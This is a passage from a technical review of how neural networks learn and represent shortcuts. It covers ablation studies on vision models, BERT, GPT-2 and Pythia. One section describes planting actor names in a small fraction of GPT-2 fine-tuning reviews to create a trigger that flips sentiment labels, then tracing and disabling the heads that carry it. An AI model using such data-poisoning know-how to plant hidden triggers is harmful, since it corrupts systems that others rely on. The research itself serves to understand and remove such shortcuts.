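| Unmodified | 22.4 | 22.4 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 79.4 | 81.7 |
| 1 | 22.4 | 30.8 | 78.9 | 80.6 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| 3 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 23.2 | 27.7 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| 5 | 22.7 | 36.6 | 78.9 | 80.6 |
| 6 | 22.4 | 33.2 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| 7 | 22.4 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 84.4 |
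| 8 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| 9 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 79.4 | 86.7 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 80.0 | 83.9 |
| 11 | 22.4 | 23.8 | 80.6 | 83.3 |

Under the strict condition, removing the shortcut's parts barely weakens the shortcut. The best accuracy gain on Waterbirds is 2.2 points, and seven of the twelve layers show no change, probably because the threshold search removed nothing there. The best gain on CelebA is 3.3 points. The CelebA accuracies are all consistent with a test group of 180 pictures, which would mean that this gain is six more pictures classified correctly.

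The relaxed condition does better, gaining 14 points on Waterbirds at layer 5 and 9 points on CelebA at layer 9. Overall accuracy rose slightly in both cases. Still, at a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, the model misclassifies most of that group. These results are also the best from many combinations of layer and autoencoder compared on the test pictures, so they probably overstate the gain from a combination chosen in advance.

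The gains on CelebA came from removing features that Joseph and colleagues chose on CelebA itself for being more active on pictures with blond hair, the shortcut in that task. Removing random features changed worst-group accuracy by at most 0.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, so the choice of features matters. This doesn't show that the selected features represent only the shortcut. A stricter check would remove the blond-hair features on Waterbirds and the background features on CelebA.

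The selection rule may have included core features. Since most waterbirds in the standard training set appear on water, a feature that responds only to waterbirds will also be more active on pictures with water. Removing that feature would harm bird recognition, which could explain why the gains were so small when the search allowed no loss. Selecting features on a balanced set of pictures would avoid the problem.

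Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as scenery are easier to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other features, while local cues such as hair are easier to isolate in later layers. The best layers fit this pattern, but the evidence is weak because neighbouring layers often give different results, and on Waterbirds the best layer is 2 in one condition and 5 in the other.

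### Dimensions that mix both cues

Zheng and colleagues hold that single dimensions generally mix core and spurious cues. Their method, NeuronTune, therefore looks for dimensions of the last hidden layer that are associated with errors, rather than sorting dimensions into core and spurious. For each dimension and each label, it compares the median activation on misclassified pictures with the median on correctly classified ones. If the median for misclassified pictures is higher, the method sets the dimension to zero. It then refits the last layer on the original training data, using equal numbers of pictures from each class and no information about the backgrounds.

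On Waterbirds, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.4%. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 83.1% and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.0%. Without the suppression, the same procedure reached only 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA, so the refit alone doesn't explain these gains.

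Shrinking the dimensions without removing them did not improve worst-group accuracy. In a version of the CelebA experiment that used some of the validation data for the refit, setting the dimensions to zero gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. Reducing them to a fifth of their value gave 71.5%, slightly below the 73.0% without any reduction. This is probably because the refitted layer can compensate for the reduction by making its weights five times larger, but no weight can restore a dimension that has been set to zero.

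These results fit a picture in which the two cues are partly mixed. Some dimensions probably carry much more of the shortcut than others, and zeroing those probably removes a little of the core feature too. If every dimension carried the cues in the same proportions, it would be hard to explain why removing some dimensions helps so much more than refitting alone. There would also be no reason to use a method that avoids sorting the dimensions if each carried only one cue.

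The method also needs pictures that the network has not trained on. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.2% when Zheng and colleagues used such pictures to identify the dimensions, but 78.0% when they used the training pictures. They suggest that the network had memorised patterns in the training pictures, so its errors on them are less useful for identifying the shortcut.

### Memorised exceptions

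Besides using the shortcut and the core feature, a network can reduce its training error by memorising pictures. It can rely on the background for most pictures and memorise the exceptions, such as a particular gull in a forest. This improves accuracy on the minority pictures in the training set but doesn't help with new ones.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the neurons responsible in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, treating each channel of a convolutional layer as a neuron. It ranked the neurons either by the size of their weights or by how strongly a group's loss depended on them, then set the top one, two or three to zero.

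| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Disabling up to three neurons changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points in a minority group but by at most 2.2 points in a majority group. The contrast persisted after disabling ten neurons, and after giving the chosen neurons random weights instead of zeros.

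Accuracy in each minority group is about 12 points higher on training pictures than on test pictures, which gives a rough idea of how much the network memorised. The effect is small in absolute terms. The training set contains only 184 landbirds on water, so 12 points is about 22 pictures. The network also memorised far less than the one Sagawa and colleagues trained, which got every training picture right.

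The contrast also has a simpler explanation. A group with an accuracy near 50% probably contains many pictures with margins close to zero, and almost any disturbance will change some of those answers. Majority pictures mostly have wide margins, so the same disturbance leaves most of their answers unchanged. If so, the chosen neurons needn't store anything about particular pictures.

You et al. report that disabling the neurons lowered minority accuracy on the training pictures in nearly all their set-ups, while test accuracy stayed relatively stable. If narrow margins were the only cause, minority accuracy should have changed about as much on test pictures as on training pictures. The result therefore favours memorisation as the explanation for at least part of the effect. A researcher who tests ablation only on training pictures could mistake stored exceptions for a core mechanism, since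 disabling either lowers minority accuracy there.

### Costs outside the benchmark

Waterbirds has only two labels, and its backgrounds are irrelevant by design. An ablation that works there may remove something a model needs for other tasks.

Writing is one shortcut that can be removed with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. If someone writes "tiger" on a picture of another object, CLIP often answers "tiger". Joseph and colleagues compared pictures with and without added words to select features, then disabled 495 of them in the last layer, about 1% of the total. On three sets of pictures with added words, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 points. Selecting the features was easier here than on Waterbirds, because each picture appeared both with and without the added words, so the core feature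 was the same in both sets.

The ablations worked less well on natural backgrounds. Yeo and colleagues tested them on real photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass, with a thousand possible labels. Ablating the hand-labelled location heads lowered accuracy in all three CLIP models, from 54.8% to 52.6%, from 66.1% to 62.5% and from 72.7% to 71.4%. This suggests that the heads carried some useful evidence as well as misleading evidence. Their own method, using the shortcut heads it had located on Waterbirds, raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but it also strengthened the evidence for the animals.

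The location heads' output therefore seems to include information that helps identify animals even in the wrong setting. The model can still separate labels as different as "waterbird" and "landbird" without that information, but distinguishing a polar bear from an arctic fox may depend on it.

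## Do language models hold simple and grammatical rules side by side, or build one on the other?

In text, a simple rule and a grammatical one often depend on the same words, so a network has less reason to separate them than to separate a bird from its background. But researchers have found a subnetwork for each kind of rule inside small transformers trained from scratch, which suggests that the rules exist side by side. In BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, the grammatical behaviour depends on attention heads that also appear in subnetworks that follow only the simple rule. This is closer to building one rule on the other. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in pruning methods.

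### Two rules for forming a question

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Given "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the model should write "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

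For the statement "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule, which is the shortcut, gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule gives the correct "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" The two rules' outputs match on all 50,000 training questions, so λ = 1. They differ on all 10,000 statements in the generalisation test, which is scored only on whether the first word of the question is the right choice among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't". A model scores 0% if it follows the linear rule, 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule, and 25% if it guesses.

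Nothing in the training questions favours the hierarchical rule. Even so, transformers trained to predict every word of each example averaged about 75% on the generalisation test, and some runs reached 100%. They mastered ordinary questions long before they did well on this test. Transformers trained only to produce the question, only to choose its auxiliary, or only to fill in blanks did worse.

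The hierarchical rule probably comes from the rest of the training data. In another 50,000 examples, the model has to copy a statement, and these include sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing. To predict "does", the model has to connect it with "walrus" across the clause in between. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) varied the copied statements and trained 50 networks on each version. When no copied statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement had one, the networks strongly favoured the rule.

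Ahuja and colleagues also offer an explanation based on simplicity. For the related task of making verbs agree with their subjects, they wrote one grammar for each rule and scored it on how compact it was and how well it fitted the training sentences. With 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar scored better than the linear one (log-probabilities of −1006 and −1235), and a transformer trained on those sentences generalised hierarchically. With only 12 types, a cruder grammar that lets any word class follow any other scored better than both, and the transformer followed neither rule more than the other. This is a correlation across two datasets, but it is consistent with Qin and colleagues' finding that varied data lead networks to learn a general rule.

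### One network, two subnetworks

Ahuja and colleagues looked for the two rules inside a network by searching for pruning masks, which either leave each of its 48 attention heads on or switch it off by setting its output to zero. Each search had a different objective. The table describes a network after 15,000 of its 300,000 training steps.

| Search | What it rewards | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
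| None (full network) | – | 30% |
| Train-prune | Right answers on the training data | 23% |
| Gen-prune | Right answers on 100 statements where the rules disagree | 100% |
| Train\Gen-prune | Right answers on the training data, wrong ones on 100 statements where the rules disagree | 0% |

Train-prune switched off about 80% of the heads without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The subnetwork that scored 0% also got every ordinary question right. The 0% score alone shows only that it never picked the main clause's auxiliary, but the two results together strongly suggest that it used the linear rule. In a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, the researchers rewarded the linear rule's answers directly and again found both subnetworks.

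Gen-prune's result is better evidence that the simple and grammatical rules exist side by side. Switching heads off raised accuracy from 30% to 100% without changing any weights, as one would expect if those heads had been pushing the model toward the wrong auxiliary.

The two rules may still use some of the same parts of the network. Both subnetworks contain all the feed-forward layers, because only attention heads could be switched off. They may also share some heads, but Ahuja and colleagues did not measure how many.

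### When both rules can be found

Searches repeated every 1,000 steps first found a linear subnetwork after about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5% on the generalisation test. Both could still be found for most of training, even as the full network came to follow the hierarchical rule more closely. As in the vision models, the core mechanism existed well before the network's answers reflected it.

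It is less clear whether the linear subnetwork still affects the answers late in training. The hierarchical rule might outweigh it or block its output. Comparing margins on statements where the rules agree and where they disagree would help tell which, but the experiments measured accuracy instead.

In some of Qin and colleagues' training runs, generalisation accuracy kept swinging between high and low values, although accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. In the rest, it settled at either 100% or 0%. Two mechanisms of nearly equal strength could produce the swings, since a small change in the weights would be enough to reverse many answers. However, Qin and colleagues looked only at the answers, so a network that settled may have kept both mechanisms or only one.

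Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether the linear subnetwork exists because the data permit the linear rule. They added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, so that about 83% of the questions fit both rules. The full network then generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and Train\Gen-prune never found a linear subnetwork. A search through 128 combinations of pruning settings didn't find one either. The lowest generalisation accuracy in that search was 25%, the score for guessing.

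In Qiu and colleagues' networks, by contrast, a shortcut with an agreement rate of 90% survived indefinitely, and one with a rate of 60% faded. Those results might lead one to expect a fairly strong shortcut at 83%. But the hierarchical rule also helps the network predict the other words in a sentence, an advantage that the core feature in Qiu and colleagues' data lacked.

The searches found both subnetworks in networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer, but typically found neither when there was one head per layer. The one-head network still averaged about 70% on the generalisation test, compared with 60% for the network with four. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that separate subnetworks may need enough heads to develop, but they do not explain the one-head network. The search method may also be responsible for the missing subnetworks, because the one-head network's six heads can be switched on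 and off in only 64 combinations, compared with about 280 trillion for 48 heads. If one head contributes to both rules, switching it on or off cannot separate them.

### Word overlap in BERT

Bhaskar and colleagues looked for separate subnetworks in BERT. They fine-tuned it on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence implies the other. Word overlap is a shortcut in MNLI, and a test set called HANS contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the four kinds of HANS pair it handled best.

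| Kind of pair | Example (the first sentence does not imply the second) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor advised the president. / The president advised the doctor. | 86.7% |
| Prepositional phrase | First sentence: The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | 73.5% |
| Clause under "if" | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The actor ran. | 33.0% |
| Clause under a verb | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. / The tourists shouted. | 33.4% |

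The model mostly did not use the shortcut on the first two kinds of pair and mostly used it on the others. Its accuracy on MNLI was 83.3%.

Bhaskar and colleagues then pruned the model with 12 random seeds at each of two pruning levels, rewarding each subnetwork for matching the full model's predictions. Subnetworks with half the parts removed stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI but varied widely on HANS. Their accuracy on clauses under "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on swaps and 18.0% on "if" clauses, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% removed, subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but had lost almost all ability to resist the shortcut.

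Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it could handle HANS. BERT has 144 heads, so twelve random selections of 30% of them would share an average of about 144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008 heads. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core and take them as evidence that BERT does not contain separate, competing subnetworks.

The comparison with chance shows that these heads are important, but it is weaker evidence about how the two mechanisms relate. Every search selected subnetworks for how well they matched the same model's predictions. If the shortcut drives many of those predictions, its heads should appear in every successful subnetwork, even if a separate grammatical mechanism works alongside them.

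Another measure is effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given test comes within 3 points of the full model's. As the model learned to handle HANS during training, its effective size on HANS increased, while its effective size on MNLI stayed about the same. This is evidence against the model having replaced its earlier mechanism with a more compact one, which is how some researchers explain delayed generalisation in simple algorithmic tasks. But effective size would increase whether the model built grammatical rules on top of the simple ones or added them alongside, so it can't distinguish between the two.

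The same nine heads were already present in the subnetworks just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. The grammatical behaviour therefore appeared after these heads, but this order alone doesn't show that it was built on them.

### Removing the heads that match words

Four of the nine heads attend mainly from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Others attend to neighbouring words or to the marker that separates the sentences. For more direct evidence, Bhaskar and colleagues ablated each head in the full model, then three of them together.

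| Ablated | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause under "if" | Clause under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
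| These three together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

Removing three core heads, which the shortcut uses, reduced BERT's accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by only 2.9 points. If the shortcut and the grammatical rules worked in parallel, removing the shortcut's heads should have improved accuracy on swaps. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns heads that compute simple features, then adds heads that use their outputs to compute more complex ones. They point out that removing the shortcut's heads therefore can't make the model more robust.

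The model clearly needs the three heads to handle swaps, but they may not be the shortcut itself. The ablated model's accuracy was 3.6%, which means it judged that over 96% of the swapped sentences followed from the originals. It was still following the word-overlap shortcut, and more consistently than before. If these heads had been its only source of information about overlap, the shortcut should have weakened too.

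One explanation is that the heads record which word in one sentence matches which word in the other, as the grammatical check requires. The shortcut needs only a rough measure of whether the sentences contain the same words, which the model can probably get elsewhere. If so, the grammatical mechanism builds on word matching that the shortcut can also use, but not on the shortcut's conclusion. This is a weaker form of layering than a core mechanism that corrects the shortcut's answer.

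Another head in the core, head 10 in layer 10, behaves more like part of a parallel shortcut. Ablating it raised accuracy by 8 points on "if" clauses and by 5 on clauses under a verb, but lowered accuracy slightly on MNLI. BERT may therefore build one rule on the other for some grammatical distinctions and hold the two side by side for others.

Bhaskar and colleagues also describe the damage from the three heads as more than additive, but this holds for only some kinds of pair. On swaps, the separate drops in accuracy add up to 75.8 points, less than the joint drop of 83.1. On clauses under a verb, they add up to 40.9, more than the joint drop of 28.7. Accuracy on those clauses started at 33.4%, so the joint drop couldn't have reached 40.9, and we can learn little from this comparison about how the heads interact. Measuring margins instead of accuracy would be a fairer test.

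Pretraining may have supplied some of these heads. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Eight heads appeared in all the subnetworks, and five of them also belonged to the core for MNLI. Removing either head 0 in layer 4 or head 5 in layer 2 again did the most damage. The researchers suggest that these heads may already have extracted word overlap before fine-tuning.

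Results were less dramatic in other models. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, eleven heads appeared in all the subnetworks, but removing any one of them lowered accuracy on swaps by at most 10 points. GPT-2 handled only "if" clauses reasonably well, with 47.4% accuracy. Removing single core heads raised that accuracy to as high as 57.6% or lowered it to as low as 34.5%, so some core heads helped produce the grammatical answer and others hindered it.

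### Why the two studies disagree

BERT had learned to match words before it was trained on the task, and a grammatical mechanism could use that ability. Ahuja and colleagues' networks started from random weights, and their linear and hierarchical subnetworks became detectable within about 3,000 steps of each other. Their shortcut was also less useful to the grammatical rule than word matching is, because knowing which auxiliary comes first does little to identify the one in the main clause.

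The searches also had different aims. Gen-prune searches for any subset of heads that follows the hierarchical rule, whether or not the full network does. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for subsets that reproduce the full model's predictions and counted the heads those subsets shared. Their searches didn't specifically reward handling HANS well, so they could easily have missed a subnetwork that does.

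In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) searched BERT for subnetworks using a method closer to Gen-prune, also with MNLI and HANS. They first trained a simple classifier that uses only how much the two sentences overlap. During the search, they multiplied its predicted probabilities by the subnetwork's, so the subnetwork gained little from repeating what overlap already predicted. Without changing the fine-tuned weights, they found subnetworks that did much better on HANS than the full model and kept over 95% of its ordinary performance. When the search also used out-of-distribution information, it found subnetworks with almost no bias.

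A search that rewards robustness can therefore find a robust subnetwork in a biased BERT. This removes part of the conflict with Ahuja and colleagues' results, but the ablation evidence still stands, since a robust subnetwork might depend on the word-matching heads. Liu and colleagues' search could also keep or remove each of about 84 million weights individually, which gave it far more freedom than a search that can only remove whole heads.

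### Can pruning create the behaviour it finds?

With so many switches, a search may build a new mechanism instead of uncovering an existing one. Liu and colleagues found robust subnetworks even in BERT without fine-tuning. That model had never learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, so the search must have assembled that ability from more general features.

Ahuja and colleagues answer this objection by running their three searches on networks with random weights, where all of them failed. Their method also has little capacity to memorise answers, because a setting of 48 switches holds at most 48 bits of information, while 100 arbitrary choices among four auxiliaries would take 200. The generalisation test consists almost entirely of statements that the search never used.

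However, a random network is a weak control because it contains no useful features. A trained network may represent the auxiliaries and their order, and a search could combine these into a rule that the full network never uses. For example, a subnetwork that moved the last auxiliary would get the sentence about the walrus who doesn't sing right but the one about the dogs that do wait wrong. It could score 100% on the generalisation test without following the hierarchical rule.

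Something like this may have happened in another of their experiments, in which they trained networks with 10,000 added examples that fit only the linear rule. Late in training, Gen-prune found subnetworks with fairly high generalisation accuracy, but these did very badly on ordinary questions. To be convincing, a hierarchical subnetwork therefore has to do well on both the generalisation test and ordinary questions.

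Networks trained with examples that fit only the hierarchical rule are a better control than random networks. They have learned the vocabulary and sentence structures, but Train\Gen-prune found no linear subnetwork in them. This suggests that the linear subnetworks in the original networks reflect something those networks had learned. The evidence would be weaker if the search also used the added examples as training data, because the search would then reward and penalise the same behaviour.

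Even a subnetwork that passes these controls may work differently inside the full network, where other heads change its inputs. Ablating its heads in the full network, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with the heuristic core, would test whether the network's answers depend on those heads.

### Reusing earlier heads

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used Bhaskar and colleagues' pruning method to test whether a model builds later abilities on earlier ones. They first trained Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, on strings of brackets for 500 steps. Every opening bracket in these strings had a matching closing one, but pairs of different types could cross, as in "([)]". The researchers then used pruning to identify the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the brackets. Finally, they trained the full model on ordinary web text for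 10,000 steps and applied the same pruning mask to it.

The heads chosen for brackets still predicted text and distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the other half of the heads did, and better than random selections of the same size. They did worse than the full model, especially on word forms, and less so on sentence structure and meaning. The model evidently kept using these heads for English and added others.

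This supports the idea that networks build on what they already have, but brackets are not a misleading cue for English. The result also doesn't show that the heads do the same job in both languages. Their earlier training may have made them more influential, whatever they later learned to do.

### Larger language models

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise differently. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) tested six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained ten sentences labelled as following or breaking a rule, then a question about another sentence. Some rules were those of English, Italian or Japanese. Others depended only on word position. For example, one rule inserts "doesn't" as the fifth word, so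 "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct.

For each rule, the researchers estimated which 1% of neurons had the largest effect on the answer. Natural rules shared many of these neurons with each other but few with positional rules. Ablating the neurons for either kind of rule mainly reduced accuracy on that kind. This held for English and Italian in four of the models, including the largest, but not in Llama 2 or the smallest Qwen 2 model.

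Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that specialisation may increase with scale. Parameter count can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 2 and Mistral both had 7 billion parameters and only Mistral showed the selective effect. Familiarity with natural sentences doesn't explain much of the result either, since ablating the neurons for natural English rules also reduced accuracy when nonsense words replaced the vocabulary.

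The positional rules shared few neurons even with each other, which makes their separation from the grammatical rules less striking. Each prompt also taught only one rule, so the experiment never tested the two kinds against each other. It shows that large models can use mostly different neurons for different kinds of rule, but not how they resolve a conflict between a shortcut and a core feature.

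Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied a case where several kinds of evidence bear on one prediction. The opening "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that affected this choice in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

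In the smaller model, the later layers contained features for grammatical roles such as subject and object, while many features in the early layers only detected particular words. Some of these word detectors, such as one for "the", affected the choice although the word should favour neither reading. Features for both readings were often active at once. Turning up subject features, turning off object features and changing features that mark the ends of clauses reversed the model's usual preference for the comma. Making the same changes to random features had no effect.

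The model therefore combines grammatical evidence with irrelevant cues in one prediction. The grammatical features may build on the word detectors, judging by the arrangement of the layers, but Hanna and Mueller did not test those connections causally. The features they analysed were also only part of the mechanism. On a scale where 1 means that the features reproduce the full model's preference, they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another.

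A model may also use grammar for one task and not for another, even with the same sentence. Gemma 2 correctly answered 71% to 83% of yes/no questions about sentences like "The boy fed the chicken smiled", such as whether the boy fed the chicken. But the features behind these answers barely overlapped with those behind its next-word predictions. The features that most influenced the answers were unrelated to either reading of the sentence, and many simply favoured "yes" or "no".

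## Can the shortcut be switched off inside a text classifier?

Disabling BERT's word-matching heads made its grammatical judgements worse, because the grammatical rules needed the same word matching as the shortcut. Other text shortcuts use words that the core feature doesn't need. For example, an actor's name has no bearing on whether a reviewer liked the film. Eshuijs and colleagues disabled a few attention heads in GPT-2, which removed most of the influence of such a name and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary reviews. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took a similar approach with a classifier that had learned to tell professions apart by gender.

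### Names planted in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues shortened film reviews to two sentences and arbitrarily labelled one actor "Good" and another "Bad". They inserted the Good actor's name into a few positive training reviews and the Bad actor's name into a few negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2 to label reviews as positive or negative. In the main experiments, the names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. Each test review came in three versions, with the original name, the Good name or the Bad name.

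Even these few examples created a strong shortcut. A misleading name (the Good actor in a negative review or the Bad actor in a positive one) lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points across four models. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models misclassified nearly all reviews with a misleading name. At a frequency of 0.1%, even a name that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

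Unlike the backgrounds in Waterbirds, this shortcut is missing from nearly all the training data. The models had to use the text itself to label the other reviews, so the design practically guarantees that they learn a core mechanism. That mechanism was right only about 77% of the time, so using the name, which was perfectly reliable, could make the models much more accurate on reviews that contained it.

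### From the name to the label

The version of GPT-2 in these experiments has 12 layers, numbered from 0, so head 11.2 is in the last one. As in CLIP's image encoder, the outputs of the heads and feed-forward layers add up to the final activation. If z is the output of one part, its direct contribution to the label is the logit difference

LD(z) = z · (w_neg − w_pos),

where w_neg and w_pos are the vectors that convert the final activation into logits for "negative" and "positive". A score above zero means that the part favours "negative". The formula ignores the rescaling of activations just before the logits.

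Eshuijs and colleagues traced the shortcut with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the experimenter controls which later parts of the model receive the copied activation. They took 200 positive reviews containing the Bad actor and, one part at a time, replaced the model's activations with those from versions with a neutral name. They let each change affect the output directly, but not through later parts. Head 11.2 had the largest effect, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6, while the feed-forward layers had almost none.

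A second round of patching showed that the earlier parts affecting the answer through these "label heads" were mainly feed-forward layers, above all the first. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that the early layers add information about the actor to the activations at the name. The label heads then read this information and copy a signal for one label to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

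They describe this as a premature decision. In GPT-2, the activation at each word depends only on that word and the words before it, so the label information at a name can't reflect anything the reviewer writes afterwards. A reviewer might begin with excitement about the star and then say they fell asleep. The label heads operate late in the network, but they copy a signal from a point in the text before the reviewer's opinion is clear.

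A head's contribution can also be divided among the words it attends to. The score for word i is

a_i · LD(x_i V),

where a_i is the head's attention to the word, x_i is the activation at that word, and V is the matrix that turns this activation into the head's output. A name therefore scores highly if the head attends to it and its activation favours one label. Summed over the important heads, this score also picked out an unplanted shortcut, the rating "4/10" at the end of a review. It was higher for "10" than for "4", as one would expect if the label signal arises only when the rating is complete.

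Eshuijs and colleagues tested how much of the shortcut is explained by the path from the first feed-forward layer through the label heads. They gave the model reviews with a random name but patched in the Bad actor's activations along that path.

| | Random name | Bad actor | Random name, with the Bad actor's path | Effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 57% |
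| Negative reviews | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% | 69% |

The path alone is thus enough to produce more than half of the effect on accuracy in both classes. The rest presumably reaches the answer through other heads or the later feed-forward layers. The path was less distinct when the names were rarer in training, because more parts of the network contributed. Rare shortcuts may therefore be harder to disable.

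### Disabling the label heads

The next table shows one model's accuracy before and after Eshuijs and colleagues disabled the label heads.

| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 97.7 → 89.4 | 82.5 → 82.2 | 62.9 → 81.4 |
| Negative reviews | 31.6 → 61.8 | 72.5 → 73.1 | 88.7 → 74.8 |

The average drop in accuracy from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. Accuracy also fell where the name had been helping. Parallel coexistence predicts this pattern.

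The test was unlikely to detect layering, however, because very little of the network comes after these heads. The shortcut and the core mechanism probably share the start of the path and seem to separate later. The first feed-forward layer processes every word, so disabling it would presumably also damage the model's judgement of the text. The ablation cuts the connection between the name and the label without erasing what the model represents about the actor.

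Almost all of the remaining effect comes from the Good actor. After the ablation, the Bad name lowers accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the Good name still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, possibly because the two names affect the model through different heads and Eshuijs and colleagues had traced the label heads with the Bad actor. In their tests with another pair of actors, the three strongest heads for each name did not overlap.

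The Good actor's reputation in GPT-2's original training data is a less likely explanation, because the Good name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by less than a point when the same pair of names appeared in only 0.01% of the training reviews. The remaining effect is therefore probably a learned shortcut that runs through parts the ablation left intact, or that other parts restored after the label heads were removed.

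### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues studied a harder case. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the shortcut, gender, was always present and never wrong (λ = 1).

The removal of location heads from CLIP inspired their method, which uses features from sparse autoencoders instead. To find the features that mattered, they estimated how much the classifier's loss m would change if they set a feature's activation a to zero. The simplest estimate is −a · ∂m/∂a, but they used a more accurate version that averages the gradient at ten points between zero and a. This gave them 67 features.

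They then inspected each feature by hand, looking at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

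The table gives results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matches the person's gender, with "nurse" counting as a match for women. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% in this column. I calculated the majority and minority columns from the profession and gender columns.

| | Profession | Gender | Majority groups | Minority groups | Worst group |
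|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 98.7 | 52.3 | 41.5 |
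| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 91.9 |

Removing the features raised accuracy on the minority groups from 24.5% to 84.5% before any retraining. The classifier must therefore already have given weight to evidence about the profession, even though gender alone was enough to fit every training label. Pythia probably learned to represent that evidence during its earlier training on ordinary text, much as training on ImageNet supplied features for birds.

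Retraining did not bring the shortcut back, even though gender still predicted every training label. The 55 features had evidently carried most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use.

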